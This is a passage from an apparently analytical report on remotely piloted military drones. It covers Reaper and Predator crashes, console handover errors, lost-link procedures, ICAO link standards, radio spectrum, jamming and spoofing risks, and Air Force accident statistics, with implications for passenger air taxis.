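The Reaper crew in South Dakota also had an engine with no fuel, but their console worked and they knew almost immediately what had happened. The relief pilot, who was covering a colleague's restroom break, had nearly 630 hours as a primary Reaper pilot, including 55 in the previous 30 days.

According to the U.S. Air Force, the engine began to lose power at 14:03:43 Coordinated Universal Time. The pilot carried out the immediate actions for an engine failure and left the condition lever fully forward, its normal position in flight. Automatic restarts began at 14:03:50 and 14:09:31, and both failed. The crew tried a manual restart at 14:10:36. When that failed, they tried a second, which their checklist did not require.

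A restart was unlikely to work. Investigators concluded that the chafed wire inside the fuel control unit had sent voltage to the shut-off valve and closed it. They could not examine the unit because nobody had recovered it from the wreckage. However, General Atomics reproduced the jump and fall in fuel flow in its laboratory by suddenly closing that valve, which makes the explanation fairly convincing.

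While colleagues helped the crew, the acting supervisor contacted outside agencies about recovering the aircraft. A liaison officer told the crew to aim for a soft landing that would preserve the aircraft. The pilot and sensor operator looked for flat ground away from populated areas, changing the landing site a few times, and lowered the landing gear.

The crew lost the command link when the aircraft was less than 2,000 feet above the ground. They disabled the link from their end, as the procedure required, and completed the checklist. The aircraft, still carrying weapons, landed near the chosen point hard enough to collapse its landing gear. US forces removed the sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest, for a total loss of $23.6 million. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that the aircraft flew without power for nearly ten minutes.

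The Air Force found that the crew had followed its checklists correctly. A crew can take over properly and still lose the aircraft, because it cannot repair a fuel valve from a console. The crew's skill mainly affected where the aircraft came down.

### When the lever and the aircraft disagree

The mistake at Nogales had happened before. In July 2004, a crew flying a very similar General Atomics aircraft for the US Coast Guard accidentally cut off the fuel while switching operating positions, but restarted the engine. After Nogales, engineers proposed a change that would prevent crews from switching between consoles while the levers were in different positions. In October 2007, the NTSB was still waiting for details of the design and could not judge whether it worked.

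Such a block would not stop every mismatch. On 22 August 2023, a launch and recovery crew was landing a Reaper at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. According to the U.S. Air Force, the pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high on its approach, so he took over and landed by hand. It touched down normally, and he pulled the throttle lever back to idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the command link failed. A stored program set full power, and the aircraft took off again.

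The crew saw the aircraft climbing away but did not realise that the lost-link program was responsible. The throttle lever on the console was still at idle. Six seconds after lift-off, the link came back, and the engine immediately dropped to idle to match the lever. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The pilot pushed the throttle forward but also raised the nose too steeply, which made the stall worse. The aircraft hit the runway and was damaged beyond repair.

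Only one console was involved, so comparing two sets of levers would not have helped. Hobbs warns generally that when a link returns, the pilot has to make sure the console's settings do not suddenly change what the aircraft is doing. The standard response for Reaper crews was to push the throttle forward to match the program or switch off the ground transmitter. Switching off the transmitter had been the wrong decision at Nogales, but here it would probably have saved the aircraft, because the engine was running and the program was flying a normal climb.

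The automation might also have protected the aircraft if the pilot had not taken over. When the link returned, control went back to the lever only because he had been flying by hand when the link failed. He had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper and was qualified to instruct, so inexperience explains his error less easily than it explains the one at Nogales.

Something similar can happen before take-off. In a NASA presentation, a remote pilot described a handover check with the engine idling and the parking brake on. When control moved to the other station, the brake was not set there.

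The common weakness is that a lever shows what the console is commanding, or will command once it gains control, which may differ from what the aircraft is doing. A motor could move the lever to match the aircraft. It would be simpler to keep the aircraft on its existing settings until the pilot has compared them with the console's and accepted control.

### The time each failure allowed

| Accident | What the crew needed to do | How long it took | Time available |
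|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | Move the condition lever forward and restart the engine | Nobody found the error before the link ended | 2 minutes 6 seconds until the last data arrived; about 17 minutes until impact |
| Middle East, 2025 | Work through the checklist and try a manual restart | Just under 7 minutes | Nearly 10 minutes until landing |
| Kanoya, 2023 | Push the throttle forward after the link returned | 11 seconds | 4 seconds until the stall; 15 seconds until impact |

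The Nogales crew had plenty of time because the aircraft was high. They lost most of that time by switching off the transmitter after about two minutes, when they still had a working console and an engine they could probably have restarted.

The aircraft descended from about 15,000 feet to ground at an elevation of about 3,800 feet, sinking at an average of about 660 feet a minute. At that rate, it would have taken about a minute and a half to come down from 1,000 feet above the ground. The 2025 crew took several times as long to reach its first manual restart, though it was practised and following the right checklist. At low height, a remote pilot may have time to take one correct action but not to work out what it should be.

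At Kanoya, the pilot had four seconds to recognise that the link had returned, remember the lever and move it, which even an alert pilot would have struggled to do. The crew had a better chance during the 15 seconds without a link, when they could have set the throttle correctly.

### Briefings and spare staff

At Nogales, the 03:00 changeover included a briefing. The more dangerous change came half an hour later, when the same pilot moved to another console and had nobody to brief him on its settings. He was supposed to check them using a checklist read by a second person.

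It is less clear what the relief pilot learned in August 2025. The Air Force's account describes a changeover briefing in one passage but elsewhere leaves open whether there was one. The investigators listed inadequate planning or briefing as a relevant human factor, but not as a cause. They also found that nobody had told the crew about a complete engine change three days before the failure. The flight was the aircraft's first since that change.

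Most Air Force aircraft need a check flight after an engine change, but the Reaper does not. A check flight might not have caught the fault, because the replacement engine ran normally for 18 hours and 40 minutes before failing. Still, it seems odd not to tell a pilot about such a recent major repair. A crew that knew about it might have watched the engine readings more carefully.

A handover can also expose a mistake. One pilot told Hobbs that a relief crew had caught an out-of-date lost-link plan that would have taken the aircraft through high ground. To catch such errors, the incoming crew has to check the aircraft's stored settings instead of relying on a colleague's assurance that nothing has changed.

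Extra people are useful only if they know what to do. Besides the pilot, the Nogales station had a camera operator, a technician and a sensor operator. The camera operator left just when the checklist called for two people in the seats. The technician spent part of the emergency opening a program to record what was wrong with the frozen console. The instructor was in another building and spotted the lever soon after he arrived. In South Dakota, each person who came in took over a specific task, so the relief pilot could concentrate on flying.

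Having too many people respond can also be a problem. In the NASA presentation, a pilot complained that several people feel responsible for an uncrewed aircraft, so "many people run to the GCS" (ground control station) when it needs attention. A ground crew therefore has to decide beforehand who commands and who helps. The NTSB wanted CBP to keep a backup pilot, or someone equally capable, readily available.

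At Kanoya, the squadron was short of staff and the pilot was acting as his own operations supervisor. The investigators found no evidence that this contributed to the accident, and a supervisor in another room could hardly have arrived in time. To take over after a failure close to the ground, a spare pilot must already be at the console and following the flight.

### With passengers on board

The Nogales crash would probably have killed or seriously injured anyone on board. The fuselage broke apart near the forward fuel tank, its fuel bladders burst, and the wreckage spread 95 feet up a slope of about 45 degrees.

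Any survivors would also have waited a long time for help. Searchers found the wreck at 06:30, more than two and a half hours after the impact, because the aircraft's emergency beacon had separated from its antenna. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA, air traffic control did not issue a missing-aircraft alert, even though the responsible controllers did not know where the aircraft was for nearly three hours. The control centre's manager later explained that he had not considered the crash an aircraft accident because nobody was on board. Controllers would presumably have raised the alarm much sooner for an aircraft carrying passengers.

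Passengers might even have helped the Nogales crew, because they would have heard the engine stop. If they had called the ground within the first two minutes, they could have given the pilot this crucial information. That would have required a voice link that still worked on battery power, and passengers who understood what they were hearing.

It is harder to judge whether passengers would have survived the August 2025 landing. The aircraft came down near its chosen point under some control, so those in well-designed seats might have. But the landing gear collapsed, and the Air Force gives no figure for the force of the impact.

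The crew looked for isolated ground and tried to preserve the aircraft, which US forces then destroyed. With passengers aboard, their priorities would certainly have been different. They would have needed a place that ambulances could reach, perhaps close to a town, and would have had to weigh the occupants' chances against the danger to people on the ground. Losing the link would also have mattered more, because nobody could have steered around a ditch or vehicle that became visible only in the last few hundred feet.

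Switching off the transmitter at Nogales was risky, but the aircraft was empty and over thinly populated desert. The same decision would be hard to defend with people in the cabin, at least until the crew had made sure that the engine was running.

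## What happens when the radio link is lost

A crew that switches off its transmitter, as at Nogales, relies on the plan stored in the aircraft. That plan must also work when the link fails by accident, perhaps hours after anyone last checked it. On a passenger flight with no pilot on board, the passengers' safety would depend on the plan until the link came back.

### How the link can fail

Direct radio needs a clear path between the ground antenna and the aircraft's antenna. Hills and the curve of the Earth can block this path. Over flat ground, the maximum range in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With the ground antenna 10 metres up, this gives about 290 kilometres for an aircraft at 15,000 feet but only 85 kilometres for one at 1,000 feet. An aircraft that loses height can therefore lose its link, as the Predator did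 near Nogales.

A satellite link reaches beyond the horizon, but the aircraft's antenna has to stay pointed at the satellite. A wing or the tail can block the signal in a steep turn. Heavy rain weakens higher-frequency signals, and a fault in the pointing mechanism can cut the link. Even when the link works, the delay described earlier is a drawback.

A cellular network passes the aircraft from mast to mast, as it does a phone. The masts mainly serve people on the ground, so coverage higher up can be patchy. Because an aircraft is in view of many masts at once, its signals can interfere with those of other users. The network may also have little spare capacity where many people are using their phones, such as at a full stadium.

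All three routes depend on equipment at the ground station and usually on a network company's cables too. It can be hard to tell which part has failed. At Nogales, the technician heard the engine warning and thought the backup satellite link had been lost.

### Availability, continuity and integrity

Engineers measure a link's dependability in three ways. *Availability* is the probability that the link is working when the pilot needs it. *Continuity* is the probability that a working link will keep working for a stated period, such as the next hour. *Integrity* is the probability that a message arrives without an undetected error.

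A link with 99.9% availability is down for about 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. That could be one long outage, which would stop a company's flights for a day, or more than 3,000 ten-second dropouts, which would disrupt flights all year. Availability is the same in both cases, but continuity is very different.

Poor link integrity can be more dangerous than losing the link. If an order to climb to 3,000 feet arrives as 8,000 feet and the aircraft follows it, the lost-link plan won't start, because the link still appears to work. Digital links therefore add check codes to their messages and discard any that arrive damaged, so the damage causes a short gap in communication instead of a dangerous error.

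The length of each interruption in the radio link matters too. In the 2023 *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector*, published by ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, ICAO said it was developing a combined performance requirement that would also limit how long an interruption may last.

### The stored plan, step by step

**Timeout.** A brief dropout should not send an aircraft off its route. Under ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a link counts as interrupted if it is silent, too slow or too unreliable. It counts as lost only when the interruption outlasts a set limit, the "lost C2 Link decision time". Until then, the autopilot can hold its last settings.

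ICAO gives no figure for how long the link can be down before the aircraft starts its lost-link plan, because the limit has to suit the airspace. If the limit is too short, the aircraft will repeatedly start the plan unnecessarily, and if it is too long, the aircraft will fly on with nobody able to correct it. At 100 knots, an aircraft covers half a kilometre in ten seconds, which hardly matters over a desert but matters a great deal on the approach to a landing pad.

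A transponder is a radio on the aircraft that answers air traffic control radar with a four-digit code, called a squawk code. *Summary of Amendments Amendment 92 to Annex 10 Vol IV* (2026), from Fiji's aviation authority (CAAF), lists 7400 as the code for a lost command link. The aircraft has to select it automatically because the crew can no longer do so.

**Climb or hold.** The aircraft then stays at its current height or climbs to one the crew chose beforehand. Climbing clears high ground and may bring the ground antenna back into view, but it can also take the aircraft through heights that other traffic is using.

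**Stored route.** Next, the aircraft flies a list of waypoints, often to a place where it can circle away from towns and busy routes. Crews load this route before take-off and can change it in flight only while the link works.

**Reconnection.** Meanwhile, the crew tries a backup link, restarts equipment or asks another ground station to make contact. Under Volume VI, a lost-link state continues until the remote pilot takes an action, even if the link has returned.

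This rule might have saved the Reaper at Kanoya by giving the pilot time to move the throttle lever. But it would not have forced him to move it, because the standard does not require the console to match the aircraft before the pilot confirms.

**Landing or a planned crash site.** If contact doesn't return by a set time or fuel level, an aircraft that can land automatically flies to a runway and lands. One that can't can only circle until a crew reconnects or the fuel runs out, so its lost-link plan may have to end where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone.

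An air taxi can't use a planned crash site, and if it is battery-powered, it can't circle for long either. It will usually have to plan to continue to its destination or land somewhere closer, and whichever site it uses has to be free when it arrives.

### What air traffic control needs to know

When an aircraft loses its link, a controller can move other aircraft out of its way but cannot give it instructions. The controller therefore needs to know in advance how long the aircraft will stay on its current course, what height and route it will then take, where and for how long it will circle, and where it will come down. According to ITU, ICAO's approach is to have both crews and controllers know the procedures, so that the aircraft behaves predictably.

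If the command link fails, the controller also needs another way to reach the crew, because a remote pilot's voice often travels over that link to a radio on the aircraft, which relays it to the controller. A telephone is a simple backup, provided both sides have the right number and someone answers.

The 2023 draft of ICAO's operating rules for remotely piloted aircraft (Annex 6, Part IV) required pilots to notify air traffic control as soon as practicable when the lost-link procedure started, and again when the link returned. Notifying controllers by phone may be adequate for one border drone, but it would be a poor way to manage dozens of air taxis over a city, particularly if an outage affected several at once. Controllers would need to see each aircraft's current lost-link plan on their screens.

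Other aircraft may not move out of the way in time, and some may not be talking to a controller. ICAO therefore wants remotely piloted aircraft flying under instrument flight rules to have automatic collision avoidance that still works without the link, unless the remote pilot can meet the responsibility to avoid collisions in some other way.

### When the stored plan fails

Both stored programs worked as designed, but the aircraft at Nogales had no engine power to climb, and the one at Kanoya had just touched down.

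Plans also go out of date. In Hobbs's account, a relief crew caught one that had. A route that is safe at the start of a 20-hour sortie may later lead through a thunderstorm, to a closed airfield or into airspace someone else has reserved. The crew has to keep revising a plan it hopes never to use, and a tired crew might put this off.

Sometimes the aircraft doesn't follow the plan. In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to its base but flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered restricted airspace. Its operators regained control through another ground station, and the Navy blamed a software fault. In September 2009, a crew lost control of a Reaper in Afghanistan, and it kept flying towards the border until a US fighter shot it down over the north of the country.

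More testing might well have caught the Fire Scout's fault, but testing every combination of lost link, weather, aircraft fault and phase of flight is harder. Short, repetitive routes should help air taxis, because a company can check a few dozen routes far more thoroughly than the Air Force can check every place a Reaper might go.

### How often a fleet would lose its links

Drone operators seldom publish how often they lose the link. In 2014, The Washington Post found that links had failed around the time of the crash in more than a quarter of the military drone accidents it examined. This figure covers only accidents, so it leaves out aircraft that lost the link and landed safely. It also doesn't separate link failures that caused a crash from those that happened because the aircraft was already going down.

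Suppose a company has 100 air taxis, each making 30 ten-minute flights a day, every day of the year. That is 1,095,000 flights and 182,500 flight hours a year. If the link has a continuity of 99.9% per flight hour, meaning a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it in any given hour, the company would lose a link about 183 times a year on average (182,500 × 0.001).

| Continuity per flight hour | Expected lost links a year | Average number of flights per lost link |
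|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 183 | 6,000 |
| 99.99% | 18 | 60,000 |
| 99.999% | 1.8 | 600,000 |

These continuity figures are illustrations, not measurements. In the first row, a passenger who flew twice every working day would be on a flight that lost its link about once in 12 years, but the company would have a lost link every two days. If landing takes the last minute of each flight, about 18 of the company's 183 lost links a year would happen during landing.

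A second link helps a lot if it fails independently of the first. With 99.9% continuity for each, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in a million, or about one such case every five and a half years for this fleet. But if one failure in 100 had a cause that disabled both links, such as an electrical fault, the fleet would have nearly two complete losses a year from shared causes alone. Adding a third or fourth link would make little difference unless it was unaffected by those causes.

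Regulators commonly require that a failure that would kill everyone on board a large airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If the aircraft could not land safely without its link, a 99.9% link would miss that target by a factor of a million. Even two fully independent links would miss it by a factor of a thousand. Air taxis may face a different target, but plausible improvements in radio equipment seem unlikely to close a gap that large.

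The aircraft therefore has to be able to finish the flight alone. ICAO's airworthiness standards, in Annex 8, also require the system to have a means of "continued safe flight and landing" after it loses the link. Besides following a route, the aircraft has to avoid other traffic, find a free place to land and cope with at least some faults, because the fault that disables the link can also disable something else. At Nogales, for example, the aircraft lost its backup link because its engine had stopped.

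The possibility of losing the radio link weakens the claim that a human on the ground will step in if anything goes wrong. The human can improve many outcomes, but a company can't count on that help in any emergency that might also cut the link.

### Jamming, false signals and hijacking

A *jammer* transmits noise on the link's frequency so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Jamming the command link causes a lost link, which a good stored plan should handle. But the plan requires the aircraft to know its position, usually from navigation satellites such as GPS. Their signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam too.

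*Spoofing* means sending false navigation signals so the receiver calculates the wrong position. It can be more dangerous than jamming because the aircraft may show no fault while it flies to the wrong place. To *hijack* the command link, an attacker would have to send commands that the aircraft accepted as its crew's. Eavesdropping is much easier. In 2009, US officials confirmed that militants in Iraq had captured unencrypted video from US drones, but this did not give them control of any aircraft.

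The cause of the best-known case is still disputed. In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy US surveillance drone. Iranian officials said their forces had brought it down electronically. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the command link, which put the drone on autopilot, and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction.

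The drone's condition is consistent with Iran's account but doesn't prove it. An aircraft can come down fairly gently after a malfunction, as the Reaper did in August 2025. Military GPS receivers can also use encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake, but nobody outside the programme can be sure what this drone was using at the time. The cause remains uncertain without the drone's flight data.

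Spoofing a drone is possible in principle. In 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone descend during an authorised test. The drone used the open civilian signal, so the test reveals little about the RQ-170, but it is relevant to air taxis, which would normally depend on civilian signals too.

Encryption hides the content of a message, authentication proves who sent it, and replay protection stops an attacker from recording a real command and resending it later. Together they make hijacking very difficult, as long as the keys stay secret and nobody breaks into the ground station. They do nothing against jamming, because a jammer only has to drown out the message.

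Redundant links protect better against jamming, particularly if they use different frequencies and come from different directions. A jammer on the ground may block the signal from a nearby mast but be less effective against a satellite antenna that points upwards.

Inertial navigation helps when GPS is jammed or spoofed. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the aircraft's movements, and a computer adds them up to work out how far it has travelled from a known starting point. The system needs no outside signal, but its errors grow over time. A typical airliner unit drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, or roughly 300 metres over a ten-minute flight. That is accurate enough to detect when GPS has jumped to the wrong place, and probably to stay on a route, but the aircraft would need cameras, radar or a local beacon to land on a small pad.

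### What ICAO's link standards require

Volume VI, which has applied since 26 November 2026, requires the ground station to show the state of the link and the quality of the service in real time, and to alert the pilot if the link is interrupted or falls below the required quality. The pilot must also get an alert if the monitoring system itself fails. A station may take over an aircraft only after confirming that its own link is good enough.

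Many of the rules concern the company that provides the network, which a pilot on board would hardly need to think about. The operator must have a service agreement with this company, even if the operator runs its own network. The company must warn of planned outages, report unplanned ones and estimate how long they will last. It may not deliberately cut a link without the remote pilot's consent.

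If the radio link is short of capacity, flight-control messages come first, followed by urgent detect-and-avoid messages and then conversations with air traffic control. The aircraft must also be able to verify at any time that an authorised station is controlling it.

Each ground station also has to log every lost link, with the aircraft's position and the probable cause if practical. These logs could provide the missing lost-link rates, but only if regulators collect and publish them. The standards require operators to keep the electronic record of link-management messages for only 30 days, unless an accident or incident investigation needs it.

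The largest gap is that Volume VI sets no minimum continuity or maximum interruption for the link. It requires only enough performance for safe operation. The 2023 draft reproduced by ITU would have the country where the aircraft is flying set the required performance, and would add detailed rules on encryption and authentication. The lack of fixed numbers is understandable, since a cargo drone over the ocean and an air taxi over a city need different links. But a passenger who knows that an aircraft meets ICAO standards still knows little about how often its link fails.

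The first edition also marks the chapters on particular satellite and ground radio systems "to be developed". Countries have to put ICAO's standards into their own rules or notify ICAO of any differences. Fiji, for instance, drew up a national version, CAAF's *SD-ATELCOM Vol VI* (2025), with the same starting month as ICAO's. The standards are for international civil aviation, so they do not bind military Reapers, and the rules for an air taxi that never leaves its country depend on what that country's regulator adopts.

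Annex 8 may affect designers more. Since the same date, it has required the type certificate of a remotely piloted aircraft to cover the ground station and the command link, so a manufacturer that follows it can't have the aircraft approved separately from the link.

### Frequencies for the link

A radio link needs frequencies that other users won't crowd. Most commercial drones in the United States use unlicensed bands, including those used for Wi-Fi, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Opens Drone Comment Period as Covered List Takes Shape*. These bands are cheap and convenient, but nobody guarantees that they will be clear, so they would be a weak basis for a passenger service.

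The main band set aside for drone control is 5,030–5,091 MHz, which an international conference made available in 2012. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian radio use in the United States, adopted its first rules for the band in August 2024. Under the FCC's *Spectrum Rules and Policies for the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), automated frequency managers will assign channels in part of the band. Until they are running, operators can get temporary access to 5,040–5,060 MHz by coordinating with the FAA and registering with the FCC. The long-term plan for the whole band was still in development when *Inside Unmanned Systems* described it.

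International rules are incomplete too. Some airport communications and landing systems use parts of the same frequency range, and ICAO's *Air Navigation Work Programme* lists the rules for sharing it under 2027. Satellite links can use bands reserved for aviation safety or, under certain conditions, commercial satellite bands. The commercial bands lack the special legal protection from interference that safety bands have, so the operator must compensate with its own procedures.

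In autumn 2026, the FCC opened several lower bands to drones. On 29 October, it dropped a decades-old restriction that had kept them out of 50 MHz of cellular spectrum around 800 MHz, which they may now use for both control and payload data such as video. *FCC to Auction 25 MHz of Midband Spectrum, Changes Drone Rules* (Kurz, 2026) reports that the agency considers modern networks able to prevent the interference that led to the restriction. The FCC also confirmed that Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft, may use its separate 800 MHz air-to-ground band to communicate with drones (AIN, *FCC Confirms Gogo 800-MHz Spectrum Can Serve Uncrewed Aircraft*, 2026).

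On 19 November, the FCC opened a 450 MHz aviation band to flight-safety data for drones and air taxis. Until then, the band had carried only voice calls from aircraft at high altitude. AIN's *FCC Opens 450-MHz Band to Drone and eVTOL Data Links* (2026) reported that the only company eligible for the nationwide licence is Aura Network Systems, which already holds the licences for all 54 ground stations.

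Under the draft order, Aura can choose between two coverage targets for the contiguous United States and Hawaii. It can cover 90% of the area at 5,000 feet within eight years, while keeping its present coverage at 25,000 feet, or cover 70% at 400 feet. It will lose the licence if it misses the eight-year target. Aura had asked for the 5,000-foot option, saying its customers mostly fly between 3,000 and 10,000 feet.

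The higher target is cheaper to meet because each station reaches farther at greater altitude. By the range formula, a station with a 50-metre mast reaches about 190 kilometres at 5,000 feet but only 75 kilometres at 400 feet, so it covers more than six times the area at the greater height. An air taxi on a ten-minute trip may never reach 5,000 feet. Aura could therefore meet its target and still leave air taxis without a link during take-off and landing. A passenger service would need either extra stations near its landing pads or a second network.

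ICAO's examples of suitable ground-based frequencies don't include any of these 450 and 800 MHz bands. A US air taxi might be able to use them at home if the FAA accepts the link, but its manufacturer may have to fit different radios to sell the same aircraft abroad.

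## The accident record of military drones

The crashes at Nogales and Kanoya help explain how a takeover fails, but a few cases can't show how often large drones crash. The best figures come from the US Air Force, which has flown these aircraft for millions of hours and calculates an accident rate for each type.

### How the Air Force counts

The Air Force calls accidents "mishaps" and sorts them by severity. According to Air Force Times (2024), a Class A mishap causes a death or permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft, or does more than $2.5 million of damage. A Class B mishap does between $600,000 and $2.5 million of damage, leaves someone with a permanent partial disability, or puts at least three people in hospital. Under Defense Department rules, losing a Reaper automatically counts as Class A, but losing a small drone does not.

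The Air Force measures mishaps and destroyed aircraft per 100,000 flight hours. The Air Force Safety Center (2003), which keeps the records, has calculated separate rates for drones since at least the start of 2003.

Only flight mishaps count towards the rate, broadly those between the start of the take-off run and the moment the aircraft leaves the runway after landing. On 7 September 2023, a Reaper's spinning propeller killed Stephanie Rodriguez-Cosme, a 32-year-old test engineer, during ground tests. Investigators found that her training for taking readings with the engine running had been wrong, and that the team was rushing after earlier delays. Her death was a Class A mishap, but it did not raise the Reaper's flight mishap rate because nobody was about to fly the aircraft.

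The rate also leaves out aircraft that an enemy shoots down, but it includes accidents on combat missions, such as the engine failure of August 2025.

The cost threshold for a Class A mishap rose from $1 million in fiscal 2009, the year of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Flying Mishap Rate Is Down*, to $2 million in fiscal 2015, when the magazine reported 16 Class A drone mishaps. A hard landing that did $1.5 million of damage would have been Class A in 2009 but Class B in 2015. Inflation has the opposite effect, because the same repair costs more each year. The rate for destroyed aircraft avoids both problems, so it is better for comparing distant years.

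### Two decades of Reaper accidents

The Safety Center's table for the Reaper covers fiscal years 2001 to 2021 (October 2000 to September 2021). In that time, Reapers flew 2,673,310 hours and had 62 Class A mishaps. Accidents destroyed 43 aircraft.

- Class A rate: 62 ÷ 2,673,310 × 100,000 = 2.32
- Destroyed aircraft rate: 43 ÷ 2,673,310 × 100,000 = 1.61

That is one Class A mishap for every 43,000 hours or so, and one destroyed aircraft for every 62,000.

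The yearly rate fell nearly tenfold, from a peak of 5.50 in 2015 to 0.58 in 2018, but these rates are based on about 11 mishaps in 2015 and two in 2018. Even if the underlying danger never changed, luck alone would produce more mishaps in some years than in others.

Statisticians usually model rare, independent events such as these mishaps with the Poisson distribution, which gives a range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced the observed number. The hours for the single years below are calculated from the mishap counts and rates.

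| Fiscal years | Class A mishaps | Flight hours | Rate | 95% range for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11 | About 200,000 | 5.50 | 2.7 to 9.8 |
| 2018 | 2 | About 345,000 | 0.58 | 0.07 to 2.1 |
| 2001–2021 | 62 | 2,673,310 | 2.32 | 1.8 to 3.0 |

The ranges for 2015 and 2018 don't overlap, so the Reaper probably became safer between those years. It is unclear by how much, since one more crash in 2018 would have raised that year's rate by half. Comparing the worst year with the best also exaggerates the change.

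Smaller changes are weak evidence that the danger has changed. Suppose a fleet has three serious mishaps one year and six the next, with the same number of flight hours. The count has doubled, but even if the danger was the same in both years, nine mishaps would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

### The record up to 2026

More recent figures mostly combine the Reaper with the Air Force's other large drones. Together they had three Class A mishaps in 2018, six in each of the next three years, four in 2022, nine in 2023, seven in 2024 and three in 2025 by early August, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025). The engine failure at the end of August destroyed another Reaper, so the 2025 total should be at least four.

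Air Force Times (2022) reported a Class A rate of 1.96 for the drones in fiscal 2021, compared with 0.94 for crewed aircraft. By fiscal 2023 the rates had risen to 2.91 for drones and 1.18 for crewed aircraft. The 2023 drone rate was the highest since 2016, when it was 3.58. Six of the ten aircraft the Air Force lost in accidents in fiscal 2023 were Reapers. The causes of the Reaper losses included engine failures, electrical failures and loss of control.

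Nine mishaps at a rate of 2.91 per 100,000 flight hours imply about 309,000 hours flown. The underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 5.5. The Reaper's long-term average of 2.32 is well inside that range, so the bad year could have been either a real setback or bad luck.

The latest figures cover all Air Force aircraft. In fiscal 2025, the service had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. Preliminary data to late May 2026 listed 11 Class A mishaps, the lowest rate of the decade so far. Drones account for too few of the mishaps for anyone to work out their rate from the total.

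Military drones' accident rates seem to have improved most in the early years of service. Air Force Times (2018) found that the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk all had high accident rates when they were introduced, and that the rates fell sharply as crews gained experience, then levelled out. No later evidence clearly departs from that pattern.

### Reapers lost in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began military operations against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service tracks U.S. aircraft losses for Congress in *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which it updated on 5 October. By then, 81 aircraft had been lost or damaged, according to Scanlon's *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (2026).

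The count includes aircraft lost or damaged in strikes, operations and accidents, although its title has the word "combat" in it, according to Nieberg's *81 US military fighters, helicopters, and drones have been lost or damaged* (2026). The Aviationist's *Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft Damaged* (2026), which covers the May version, reports that the researchers also had to rely on public information. Dividing the total by flight hours would therefore give neither an accident rate nor a combat loss rate.

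Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* counted at least 16 Reapers downed over Iran by mid-April, separate from the seven that the Houthis shot down in Yemen in spring 2025 and the 12 lost in accidents since 2021. By August, the US had lost at least 45 Reapers in the war, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Donald Trump War Drains 45 MQ-9 Reaper Drones*, and a quarter of its Reaper fleet, according to Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026). If the figure of 45 is right, the US lost about as many Reapers in under six months of war as in 21 years of accidents.

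A missile strike on a slow aircraft is weak evidence of how well a remote crew supervises it, so these losses don't belong in the accident rate. Rhodes reports that some of the 45 crashed after their operators lost the link, and these are harder to classify. Iran caused the crash if it jammed the signal, but a radio equipment failure would make it an accident. Investigators may never find out which happened if the wreckage is in hostile territory.

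This year's official figures for destroyed aircraft can't include every combat loss. They list 14 Air Force aircraft destroyed by late May, losses that Air & Space Forces Magazine connects with the war. But at least 16 Reapers had been shot down by April.

The war explains only part of the fleet's decline. The Air Force had 230 Reapers in September 2024, and in May 2026 a general told senators that about 135 were left (Air Force Times, 2026). Even the 45 losses reported three months later would account for less than half of the difference, so the Air Force had presumably retired many others. It cannot quickly replace them because the production line is closed. *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026) reports that restarting the line would take two to three years. The general said that the Air Force could still keep up 56 patrols worldwide. Each remaining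 aircraft may therefore have to fly more, which could affect future accident rates.

### Did drones mature faster than fighters?

Air Force officials have often defended the drones by comparing them with the F-16, a single-engine fighter that entered service around 1980. That comparison has to account for the difference in age. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, point out that an aircraft type's cumulative accident rate generally falls as it builds up flight hours, so they compared the Reaper's early record with the early records of several crewed types.

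The figures below come from the Safety Center's Reaper table, the Defense Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005–2030*, and the Washington Post's 2014 investigation of drone crashes.

| Aircraft | Period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk | From first flight to about 2004 | 88 |
| Predator | From first flight to about 2004 | 20 |
| Predator | About 2009 to 2013 | 4.79 |
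| Reaper | About 2009 to 2013 | 3.17 |
| Reaper | Fiscal 2001 to 2021 | 2.32 |
| F-16 | From first flight to about 2004 | 4.1 |
| F-16 | About 2009 to 2013 | 1.96 |

The Global Hawk's alarming early rate comes from only a handful of accidents in a few thousand hours. The Predator's rate is more informative because the type had flown roughly 100,000 hours by then. The F-16 also had rates above ten in its first years, so the Predator's early record was bad but not unprecedented for a new single-engine military aircraft.

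The Reaper had a lower average accident rate than the F-16 did after the same number of flight hours. Over its first 2.67 million hours, the Reaper averaged 2.32, little more than half the F-16's average of 4.1 through 2004. F-16s had flown far more hours by then, and their accident rate had been falling, so their average at 2.67 million hours must have been higher than 4.1.

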